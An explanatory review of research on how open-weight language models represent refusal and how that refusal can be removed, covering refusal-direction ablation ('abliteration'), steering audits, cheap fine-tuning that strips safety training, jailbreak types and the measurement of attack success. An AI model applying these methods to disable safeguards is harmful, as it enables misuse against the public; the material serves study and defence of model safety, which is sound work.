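# Internal representations and the removal of safeguards from open-weight AI models

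## Open weights, refusal training and what a model represents inside

A large language model is a program that turns text into more text through a long chain of arithmetic, governed by numbers called weights. A large model has billions of weights, which its developer sets by training the model first on an enormous body of writing and then on examples of how it should respond to users. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. If the developer keeps the weights private and people can use the model only through the developer's service, as with Anthropic's Claude, it is a closed model.

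Developers of both kinds generally train their models to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that in 13 open-weight models this behaviour depends on a single pattern in the internal calculations, which anyone with the weights can erase. Copies altered this way are shared as "abliterated" models. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 of them on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, up from about 600 in 2024.

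The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for policymakers, uses "open-weight" instead of the common term "open source" because most developers of such models publish the weights without the training data or training code.

### What publication changes

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but cannot undo the release afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defining feature of open-weight releases. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open-weight models itself.

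In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that people were downloading that model more than three million times a month and that nobody could recall the copies. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

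When the developer of an open-weight model finds a flaw, it can only publish a corrected version and hope that users switch, including companies that have built products on the old one. The developer of a closed model can correct the flaw on its own servers, which gives every user the new version at once. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot monitor for misuse on private machines, because it cannot see what users ask or trace a harmful output to an account.

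Many users value open weights because their data stay with them and no provider can change or withdraw a model they depend on. Researchers who study how models work internally often need the weights too, because a closed model's ordinary interface does not expose them.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards on a server

Safeguards, in the broad sense, are all the measures that should stop harmful use. They do not all sit in the same place.

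To train a model to refuse, a developer gives it many harmful requests paired with the kind of response it should give, and training adjusts the weights until the model tends to decline. OpenAI trained gpt-oss in this way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company also filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the text from which the model first learned. Filtering aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in and trains the model not to share it. The effects of both are stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too.

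Other safeguards are programs and procedures on the developer's servers, separate from the model. One filter may check the request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. The developer can also verify who its customers are, log what they ask and ban accounts. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this can be very valuable, but whoever runs the model can leave the filters off.

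*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that a developer that publishes its weights has to fall back on measures such as refusal training, because monitoring, filters and bans need control over access. People with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, for example by editing the model's internals or by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the examples are harmless and nobody intends to weaken it.

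With a closed model, a blocked request may never have reached the model. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, a safety filter stopped 2% of requests, and the models refused most of the rest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logged such blocks separately from refusals because nothing the user says next can reverse a block.

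### Activations and directions

The model splits its input text into short pieces and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each piece. This list, called an activation, is typically thousands of numbers long and can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

Much research on the inside of models starts from the idea that concepts correspond to directions in this space. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the activation for the Matterhorn would lie far along the directions for "peak", "pyramid" and "tallness". On this view, an activation is a sum of arrows, one for each concept present, as *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes it.

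Suppose that a tiny model's activations each consist of two numbers, and that formal tone corresponds to the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. A casual sentence produces the activation (2, 1). We can measure how strongly formality is present by multiplying the activation by the direction, number by number, and adding the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A formal sentence with the same content produces (5, 5), which gives 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.

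Activation steering means shifting that reading while the model runs. Moving the casual sentence five units along the direction takes it from (2, 1) to (5, 5), the same point as the formal sentence. The later layers then receive the same input they would get from formal text, so the model continues as if the text were formal.

Ablation means setting the reading to zero. It moves both the casual and the formal sentence to (0.8, −0.6), where the reading is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The two sentences differed only along the ablated direction, so the later layers now receive the same input for both.

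Ablating a direction removes half of what a two-dimensional activation held, but in a real model it removes only one dimension out of thousands, so it could in principle disable one behaviour and leave most others alone. The refusal direction is the one along which prompts that a model refuses differ from prompts that it answers. A person can ablate it each time the model runs or make the change permanent in the weights. The permanent change is popularly called abliteration.

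The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The weak form has considerable support, but it is hard to predict where it will apply.

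One case in their survey is a small model that researchers trained on moves from the board game Othello. When they tried to read from its activations whether a piece was black or white, their accuracy was only 62–75%. It rose to 99% when they tried to read whether the piece was "mine" or "yours" from the player's point of view. The model had directions for the state of the board, but not for the categories that people had tried first. Lee and colleagues conclude that claims about such directions make sense only for a given model, layer, definition of the concept and set of test data. This also applies to refusal, so a result from one model does not necessarily hold for another.

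The Othello researchers knew what they were looking for. Researchers who don't can use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as sums of features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. The list of possible features is long, but only a few are active for any one piece of text. Researchers name each feature after checking which texts activate it. In one small model they found a feature for words beginning with "w". In Claude 3 Sonnet they found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model's answers shifted towards the subject of the bridge. They also found features in Claude for deception, security flaws in code and harmful behaviour.

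### Access to the internals and access to the answers

Steering, ablation and sparse autoencoders all require access to a model's internals. Anyone with adequate hardware has that access to an open-weight model, but only the developer and those it chooses to admit have it to a closed model.

A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It requires only the ability to send text and read the reply, so both closed and open-weight models can be vulnerable. In technical papers, "white-box" means access to a model's internals, and "black-box" means access to its answers alone.

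The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to full publication of weights, data and code. Partway along this scale, some services let customers fine-tune a closed model, which changes its behaviour without giving them the weights. An attacker may also develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model, where the internals are fully visible, and then try it on a closed one. Researchers call it transfer when this works.

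### How researchers measure refusal

The main result reported is usually the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under attack. Deciding what counts as an answer is difficult.

The simplest method searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts any reply without them as a success. This cannot show whether a reply is coherent or harmful, so Arditi and colleagues reported both a refusal score based on the phrases and a safety score from a separate model that detects harmful content.

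The gap between "did not refuse" and "helped" can be enormous. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight types of jailbreak against three open-weight models and scored the replies in three ways. These are the average success rates for three of the eight:

| Type of jailbreak | No refusal phrase found | Trained classifier | Model judging usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
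| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Layered fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight on two measures and last on the third. The researchers read one model's final replies and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The classifier and the judge disagree in both directions, and the study had no human labels to show which was right.

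Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, did collect human labels. Five people rated 1,361 replies, which the researchers put on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching scored the replies 0.48 too high on average, and it tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order (its correlation with the human ranking was −0.39). Their own method has a language model assess whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is:

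score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero, and so does a reply that is neither specific nor convincing. This method was off by only 0.01 on average.

Phrase counting becomes less reliable after ablation. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared phrase counts with an automatic judge before and after ablation. Agreement between them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.73 to 0.40. Two model-based judges agreed with each other at 0.82. Over full-length replies, phrase counting made the attack look weaker than the judge did. It found more refusals, mainly because the listed phrases appeared late in the text.

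Newer models also word their refusals differently. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, GPT-4o gave no reason for 92% of its refusals, often using a set formula, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time. A list of refusal phrases drawn from older models will presumably miss some of the newer refusals.

Some recent studies set explicit rules for replies that are hard to classify. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as compliance, and a string of cautions with no substance as refusal. *INSEP* (2026) scores separately whether a reply refuses, whether it is coherent and whether it addresses the request. It uses a different classifier to score harm, so that one model's mistakes do not affect every score.

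Automatic judges also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them against human labels. On one set of replies, the best judge agreed with people 92.3% of the time, although its creators had also built that set, and the StrongREJECT method agreed 89.5% of the time. On a harder set without outright refusals, about a third of the replies that one widely used judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels, and each such error inflates the attack success rate.

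The number of attempts also affects the result, because many studies count a request as answered if any one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. The model answered none of them with one attempt each. With 100 attempts each, half of the requests received at least one reply that passed the usefulness judge, and the figure was 100% when measured by phrase counting.

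### Four views on what follows

Few people in this debate deny that someone with the weights can remove refusal training from most current models. The disagreement is about what developers and governments should do in response. Some argue that publishing the weights already gives up the safeguards, so a neater way of removing refusal changes little. Others want to limit which weights developers publish because refusal training is easy to remove. A more technical group wants to build safeguards that survive editing, so that developers can keep publishing weights at lower risk. Some would place duties on the websites and companies that host or sell modified models.

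These views depend on several questions of fact. If removing refusal damages a model's other abilities, an edited copy is less worrying. If jailbreaks developed on open models also work on closed ones, keeping weights private protects less than it appears to. Much also depends on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do with public sources. Some also ask whether researchers should withhold part of what they find, because work that explains refusal also helps people remove it.

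## How models represent refusal, and what changing it does

The claim that a single direction controls refusal rests on two experiments, which Arditi and colleagues ran on 13 open-weight chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model, the researchers identified one direction along which activations for harmful instructions differ from activations for harmless ones. They ablated that direction while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. The unaltered models refused nearly all of these instructions. After ablation, refusals fell sharply and the models began to write harmful replies. Llama 3 8B, for example, wrote a defamatory article about a US president that it had previously refused to write.

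In the other experiment, the researchers added the direction to the models' activations as they processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused these too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

### Why the two experiments support a causal claim

A difference in activations between harmful and harmless instructions does not show that a model uses that difference. The instructions may also differ in topic or tone, which would affect the activations too. Ablation removes the direction to test whether refusal depends on it, but refusals might also disappear because the change damaged the model. Addition tests whether the direction is enough to produce refusal. Damage alone is unlikely to make a model decline a question about yoga in fluent sentences and give a reason. Since removing the direction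 suppresses refusal and adding it produces refusal, it is reasonable to conclude that the direction helps cause refusal.

Suppose that cutting a wire silences a fire alarm, and running a current through it sets the alarm off when there is no fire. The wire affects the alarm, but we still don't know whether it carries a signal that there is smoke or a command to ring the bell, or whether other wires do the same job. Later research on refusal has mostly addressed these two questions.

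### How much the system prompt matters

To compare ablation with other attacks, Arditi and colleagues made the change permanent in several models and tested them on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own classifier for judging replies. They ran the test with and without each model's default system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. These are the attack success rates:

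| Model | Unaltered, with system prompt | Refusal direction removed, with system prompt | Refusal direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The success rate ranges from 4.4% to 84.3% with the system prompt and from 61.0% to 79.9% without it. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording did not explain the whole gap. The two families may respond differently to system prompts.

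Anyone who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the last column better indicates what they could achieve. In the middle column, a system prompt of a few lines restored much of Llama 2's protection after the researchers had removed the refusal direction, which suggests that the direction does not account for everything that stops a model from answering.

Arditi and colleagues presented their work as evidence that such a direction exists, not as a careful study of how best to identify it, and warned that the result might not hold for larger or proprietary models. They called it the "refusal direction" because of its effect, but said that it might instead represent something like "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

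### From one direction to many

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions that suppress refusal when ablated and produce it when added, while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found regions of such directions, which they call concept cones.

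A cone starts from a few directions at right angles to one another, each of which controls refusal. It contains every mixture of them with no negative amounts:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ is zero or more

The *b*s are the starting directions and the λs are the amounts. The definition excludes negative amounts because they would work against refusal. In a model whose activations have only two numbers, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give a cone that includes (0.6, 0.8) and every other direction pointing up and to the right. If refusal had such a cone, ablating any one of these directions would suppress refusal.

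The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They checked each cone by randomly sampling 256 directions from it and measuring the attack success rate after ablating each one. More of the sampled directions worked poorly in cones with more dimensions, especially in small models. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

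A cone could still reflect one mechanism that researchers can change through several directions. When two directions are at right angles, ablating one leaves the reading along the other unchanged at that point in the model. For example, if we ablate (1, 0) from the activation (5, 5), we get (0, 5), and the reading along (0, 1) is still 5. However, later layers compute with the altered activation, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction could weaken another at right angles to it in those layers.

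They therefore set a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions are independent if ablating either one does not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. The researchers found several directions that came close to this condition and still controlled refusal, although the effect weakened as they searched for more. When they ablated these directions together in Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each direction added, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from ablating the original refusal direction.

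The training method weakens the evidence for separate mechanisms. The researchers trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which they produced with the help of the original refusal direction. This may have favoured directions that imitate it. They acknowledge that shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that other regions controlling refusal may exist.

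Arditi and colleagues' experiments are compatible with this if "a single direction" means one that is enough to switch refusal off, not the only one that can. One possible reason that removing one of several independent mechanisms disables refusal is that a model refuses only when their combined signal passes a threshold. Losing any large contribution would then keep the total too low.

The number of directions may also depend on how developers train their models. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training with more varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and weaken ablation attacks. If so, refusal in the 2024 models may have a simple structure partly because developers often taught them to refuse with the same stock phrases.

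### Recognising harm and refusing

In most test sets, the model refuses the harmful prompts and accepts the rest, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent either harm or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, instead looked at harmful prompts that a model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused.

At the end of the user's instruction, activations for harmful prompts that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful prompts, but at the end of the full prompt, just before the reply, they resembled those for other accepted prompts. So the model seems to represent whether a request is harmful at the earlier position and whether to refuse it at the later one.

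The researchers compared a direction they found for harmfulness with the refusal direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In Llama 2 the similarity was only about 0.1. Yet steering along either direction made the model refuse harmless requests, so they could not show from refusals alone that the directions did different things.

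Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which steering a model along the harmfulness direction should produce a different answer from steering it along the refusal direction. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The model normally answered "No". It switched to "Certainly" when steered along the harmfulness direction, but still answered "No" when steered along the refusal direction. With a request to make a bomb, steering against the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

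In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that "No" is a real answer to the question about the cake, so if steering along the refusal direction only produced more answers of "No", it had failed to produce a refusal. The researchers replied that they named the direction for its usual effect, which is to make the model output words that mean refusal, and that the effect of those words depends on the context. They left open whether models represent the general idea of declining to answer.

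A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on their internal representation of harm. It also reports that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal. Arditi and colleagues similarly found that adding a jailbreak suffix suppressed the refusal direction in one small model.

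Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector. On persuasion-based jailbreaks against Qwen2, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. As with other filters, a person running their own copy of a model could leave the detector out.

Evidence from other languages supports the distinction between harm and refusal. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three models of 7–8 billion weights in 18 languages, using several ways of translating or rewording each request. Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused in 80% of the test conditions for languages with the most training data, such as English and Spanish, but in 31% for a group with much less, which included Turkish, Hindi and Swahili. A simple classifier could still tell harmful from harmless prompts in that second group from the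 activations, but the harm signal often did not extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, which have even less training data, the harm signal itself faded almost to chance in the later layers.

*HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that developers could use to close the gap between the two signals. The method couples the harmfulness and refusal directions so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

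### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons that have little to do with safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7–9 billion weights. Six concerned safety or content policy. The others covered requests beyond the model's abilities, requests with missing information, and harmless requests that the model refused by mistake.

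Each kind of refusal had its own direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The safety and policy directions were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or information.

These differences had surprisingly little effect on whether the model refused. The researchers steered Gemma along each direction in turn and tested it on 100 requests that it should refuse and 100 that it should answer. It refused 92–100% of the first group and 93–100% of the second, so steering made it refuse almost everything without making it better at telling the two groups apart.

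The choice of direction changed how the model refused. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgements. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly affect the style of refusal and share a single control over whether the model refuses. In Qwen 7B, however, steering along the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate about the same as without steering.

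The ablation results also point to a core shared by the different kinds of refusal, with some complications. Ablating a direction drawn from just one kind of refusal reversed at most 14% of refusals in Gemma and 39% in Llama 3 8B, although one such direction reversed 74% in Qwen. Ablating a direction drawn from all 11 kinds reversed 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen.

Joad and colleagues also report that ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, while several other kinds of refusal persisted at rates of 30–50%. This is hard to reconcile with their combined test, in which the main safety direction reversed only 2% of refusals in Gemma and 14% in Llama. The combined direction is therefore better evidence for a shared core than the safety direction. The researchers say they used these interventions to test whether the directions are relevant to refusal, not to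 establish that refusal works through them.

### What sparse autoencoders added

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the features that make up these directions in Gemma and Llama. A small set of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, while many others appeared in only one or a few and matched particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. Amplifying a few refusal features made the models refuse more, much as steering had, while amplifying randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

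Combinations of the refusal features could also closely reconstruct the 11 original directions, with average similarities of 0.85–0.97. These directions combine many of the same features in different amounts, which helps explain why they can look different but have nearly the same effect.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides further evidence, using a different method, that models represent harm and refusal separately. It compared features that appeared across all the types of harmful request tested with features specific to one type. The shared features had a stronger causal effect on refusal, so the study identifies them with refusal itself and the specific features with particular harms.

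Some refusal features seem to act as backups. Joad and colleagues summarise *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) as finding that certain features stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones. An analysis of only the features active in an ordinary refusal would miss the backups.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke the refusal direction of a small model into features for hedging, official-sounding language, politeness, apology and the standard opening of a refusal. Only the feature that produces the opening word accounted for the causal effect. The study compared refusals with wrong answers, so its findings may not apply to refusals of harmful requests. Still, they fit Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that a refusal direction can work largely by making the model produce the words of a refusal.

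Sparse autoencoders have been less impressive as a way to control refusal. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini safer by amplifying a feature linked to refusal. They compared this with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before responding:

| Change to Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Success of multi-turn jailbreaks | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge score | Maths score |
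|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 29.4% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature, moderate increase | 90.7% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature, larger increase | 96.0% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Amplifying the feature worked better on single unsafe prompts, but it also made the model refuse many more safe ones. The system prompt worked slightly better against jailbreaks spread over several turns and barely changed the knowledge and maths scores. However, on a second set of safe prompts, chosen because they resemble unsafe ones, the system prompt caused more false refusals (55.2%) than amplifying the feature at either level (36.4% and 45.6%).

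The model did not refuse any of the questions in the ability tests, so over-refusal does not explain the drop in maths scores. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be more entangled with general abilities than researchers had thought. They tested one small model with one main feature, so another autoencoder might do better. On this evidence, sparse autoencoders have helped researchers describe refusal in more detail, but a simple instruction gave a better balance between safety and usefulness.

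Joad and colleagues found that some shared features seemed to be about harm in one set of prompts and about missing abilities in another. A label such as "refusal feature" may therefore depend on which examples the researchers checked.

### Steering as a safety audit

The same interventions can test how easily someone with the weights could suppress a model's refusals. Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad*, audited eight open-weight models with two established steering methods, Universal Steering and Representation Engineering. Both look for a direction that represents a chosen concept, but they identify it differently and apply it to different parts of the model. These are the shares of 100 harmful test requests that each model answered:

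| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the only model to resist both methods. It refused most requests under weaker steering and produced nonsense under stronger steering, and the researchers found no strength in between at which it gave harmful answers. The smaller gpt-oss-20b was among the most vulnerable models, although it needed much stronger steering than the Llama models did.

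Three other models resisted one method but not the other. An auditor who had used only Universal Steering would have passed the small Phi-4 model, and one who had used only Representation Engineering would have passed the large one. Both methods scored zero on gpt-oss-120b, but a third might likewise succeed where they failed. Vulnerability also did not vary consistently with model size. The larger model was more vulnerable in the Llama and Qwen families and less vulnerable in the gpt-oss family, while the result for Phi-4 depended on the method.

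Grok 4, a model from xAI, generated the test requests and judged the answers. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to act as judges, so the results depend on a single judge. A reply could count as compliance if it gave specific steps, even if those steps would not work.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal. To separate the effects, the study compared steered replies that followed the model's original reasoning, replies that followed reasoning written under steering, and replies with no reasoning. An audit that changes only the final answer may underestimate the effect of an attacker who can also change the reasoning.

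### When harmless steering weakens refusal

Developers can also use steering for ordinary purposes, such as making a model follow a format. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether such steering accidentally weakens refusal. They steered three older open-weight models either to refuse fewer harmless requests or to produce JSON, a standard format for structured data, and then gave the models 400 harmful requests.

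Steering towards compliance raised the attack success rate of Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the steering was meant to reduce refusals and affected harmful requests as well as harmless ones. More surprisingly, steering towards JSON output raised the rate in Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%, although formatting has no obvious connection with safety.

Both kinds of steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. One automated jailbreak succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama 2 7B, about 89% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering. In these tests the developer controlled the steering and the attacker could only send text and read replies, so a closed model could have the same weakness if its developer steered it.

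Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few words of a reply. A model that starts with an opening bracket instead of "I'm sorry" tends to continue with the kind of reply it has begun. They also found that the activations for many harmful prompts had moved closer to those for harmless prompts. That evidence is weaker because they compared the activations using a two-dimensional picture, which can distort distances.

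Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards a wider range of traits. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. The changes were usually below 15 points when the researchers made harmful requests directly, and larger when they added a simple jailbreak.

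As one might expect, steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to jailbreak, but steering towards hostility to LGBTQ people made them harder to jailbreak. The effect seemed to depend on how the steering vector aligned with the refusal direction. In five of the six models, this alignment explained at least 85% of the variation in how much different vectors changed the success of one jailbreak. It explained almost none in the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B. When the researchers removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the effect on safety shrank, which supports a causal explanation.

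Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found that steering can weaken refusal without any such alignment. Even steering in random directions raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from 0% to 1–13%, depending on the model and the request. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with features from a sparse autoencoder weakened refusal about as much as steering in random directions. Of the 1,000 features tested, 668 led the model to answer at least five of 100 harmful requests. One of the most effective features represented modal verbs, such as "can" and "should".

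These features had almost no similarity to the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues think that steering can disrupt refusal while the model is still forming it, without directly suppressing the finished signal. The two studies may therefore describe different ways that steering weakens refusal. Li and colleagues used traits such as sycophancy, which plausibly have something in common with willingness to comply. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, so similarity can hardly explain its effect.

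If the damage from steering comes from overlap with refusal, developers can make steering safer by removing the overlap. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* goes further and searches for whichever part of a steering vector causes the damage. Removing that part restored much of the lost safety across several models and attacks, and largely preserved the intended effect. Screening for the kind of damage Korznikov and colleagues found seems harder, because a feature that broke refusal for one request often had no effect on others.

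## The view that publishing the weights already gives up the safeguards

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that their ablation method only "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards and does not substantially change the risk of publishing weights. Their reason was that researchers had already removed refusal by fine-tuning.

Anyone who holds the weights can undo refusal training in several cheap ways, and an attacker needs only one. Blocking the cheapest method therefore helps only as much as the next cheapest costs more:

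added cost to the attacker = cost of the next cheapest method − cost of the blocked method

If ablation costs $5 and fine-tuning costs $200, a developer who blocks ablation adds $195 to the attacker's costs. But if fine-tuning costs $2.50, it is already cheaper, so blocking ablation adds nothing. On this view, the developer gives up the safeguards by publishing the weights, whatever researchers later learn about how refusal works.

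### What it has cost to remove refusal

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, spent less than $200 fine-tuning Meta's model to stop refusing. The original refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned version refused five. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, removed refusal from the newer Llama 3 70B for less than $2.50 and from the 8B version using free computing time.

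| Study | Method | Reported cost for about 70 billion weights | What the cost covers | Harmful example answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Fine-tuning | Under $200 | Producing examples and renting a processor | Needed |
| Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | Ablation | Under $5 | Computing | Not needed |
| Volkov, 2024 | Fine-tuning | Under $2.50 | Renting a processor for 45 minutes | Needed |

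These figures cover slightly different expenses, since Volkov reused examples from earlier projects while Lermen and colleagues paid to produce theirs. None includes the researchers' time or skill. The two lowest are upper limits, so they do not show which method was cheaper. Still, any large price advantage ablation may have had over fine-tuning was gone by mid-2024.

Ablation did remove the need to write or generate harmful answers first. To remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, Lermen and colleagues needed examples of harmful requests paired with answers for the model to imitate. Arditi and colleagues needed harmful requests but no answers, and they did not have to train the model.

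### Extra risk compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a general way to make this kind of argument. They assess marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models or existing technology. An open model that repeats dangerous information from Wikipedia, for example, may add little risk.

Their framework has six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat and who might carry it out, then establishes how much risk and what defences would exist without open models. The remaining steps are to look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state which assumptions the answer depends on. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They said those six could not, on their own, show that open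 models had increased the risk, though this did not make the studies wrong.

They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. They judged the added risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable. People could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, and others without technical skills could then run the fine-tuned models on a laptop or phone. So the marginal-risk argument does not always favour open release.

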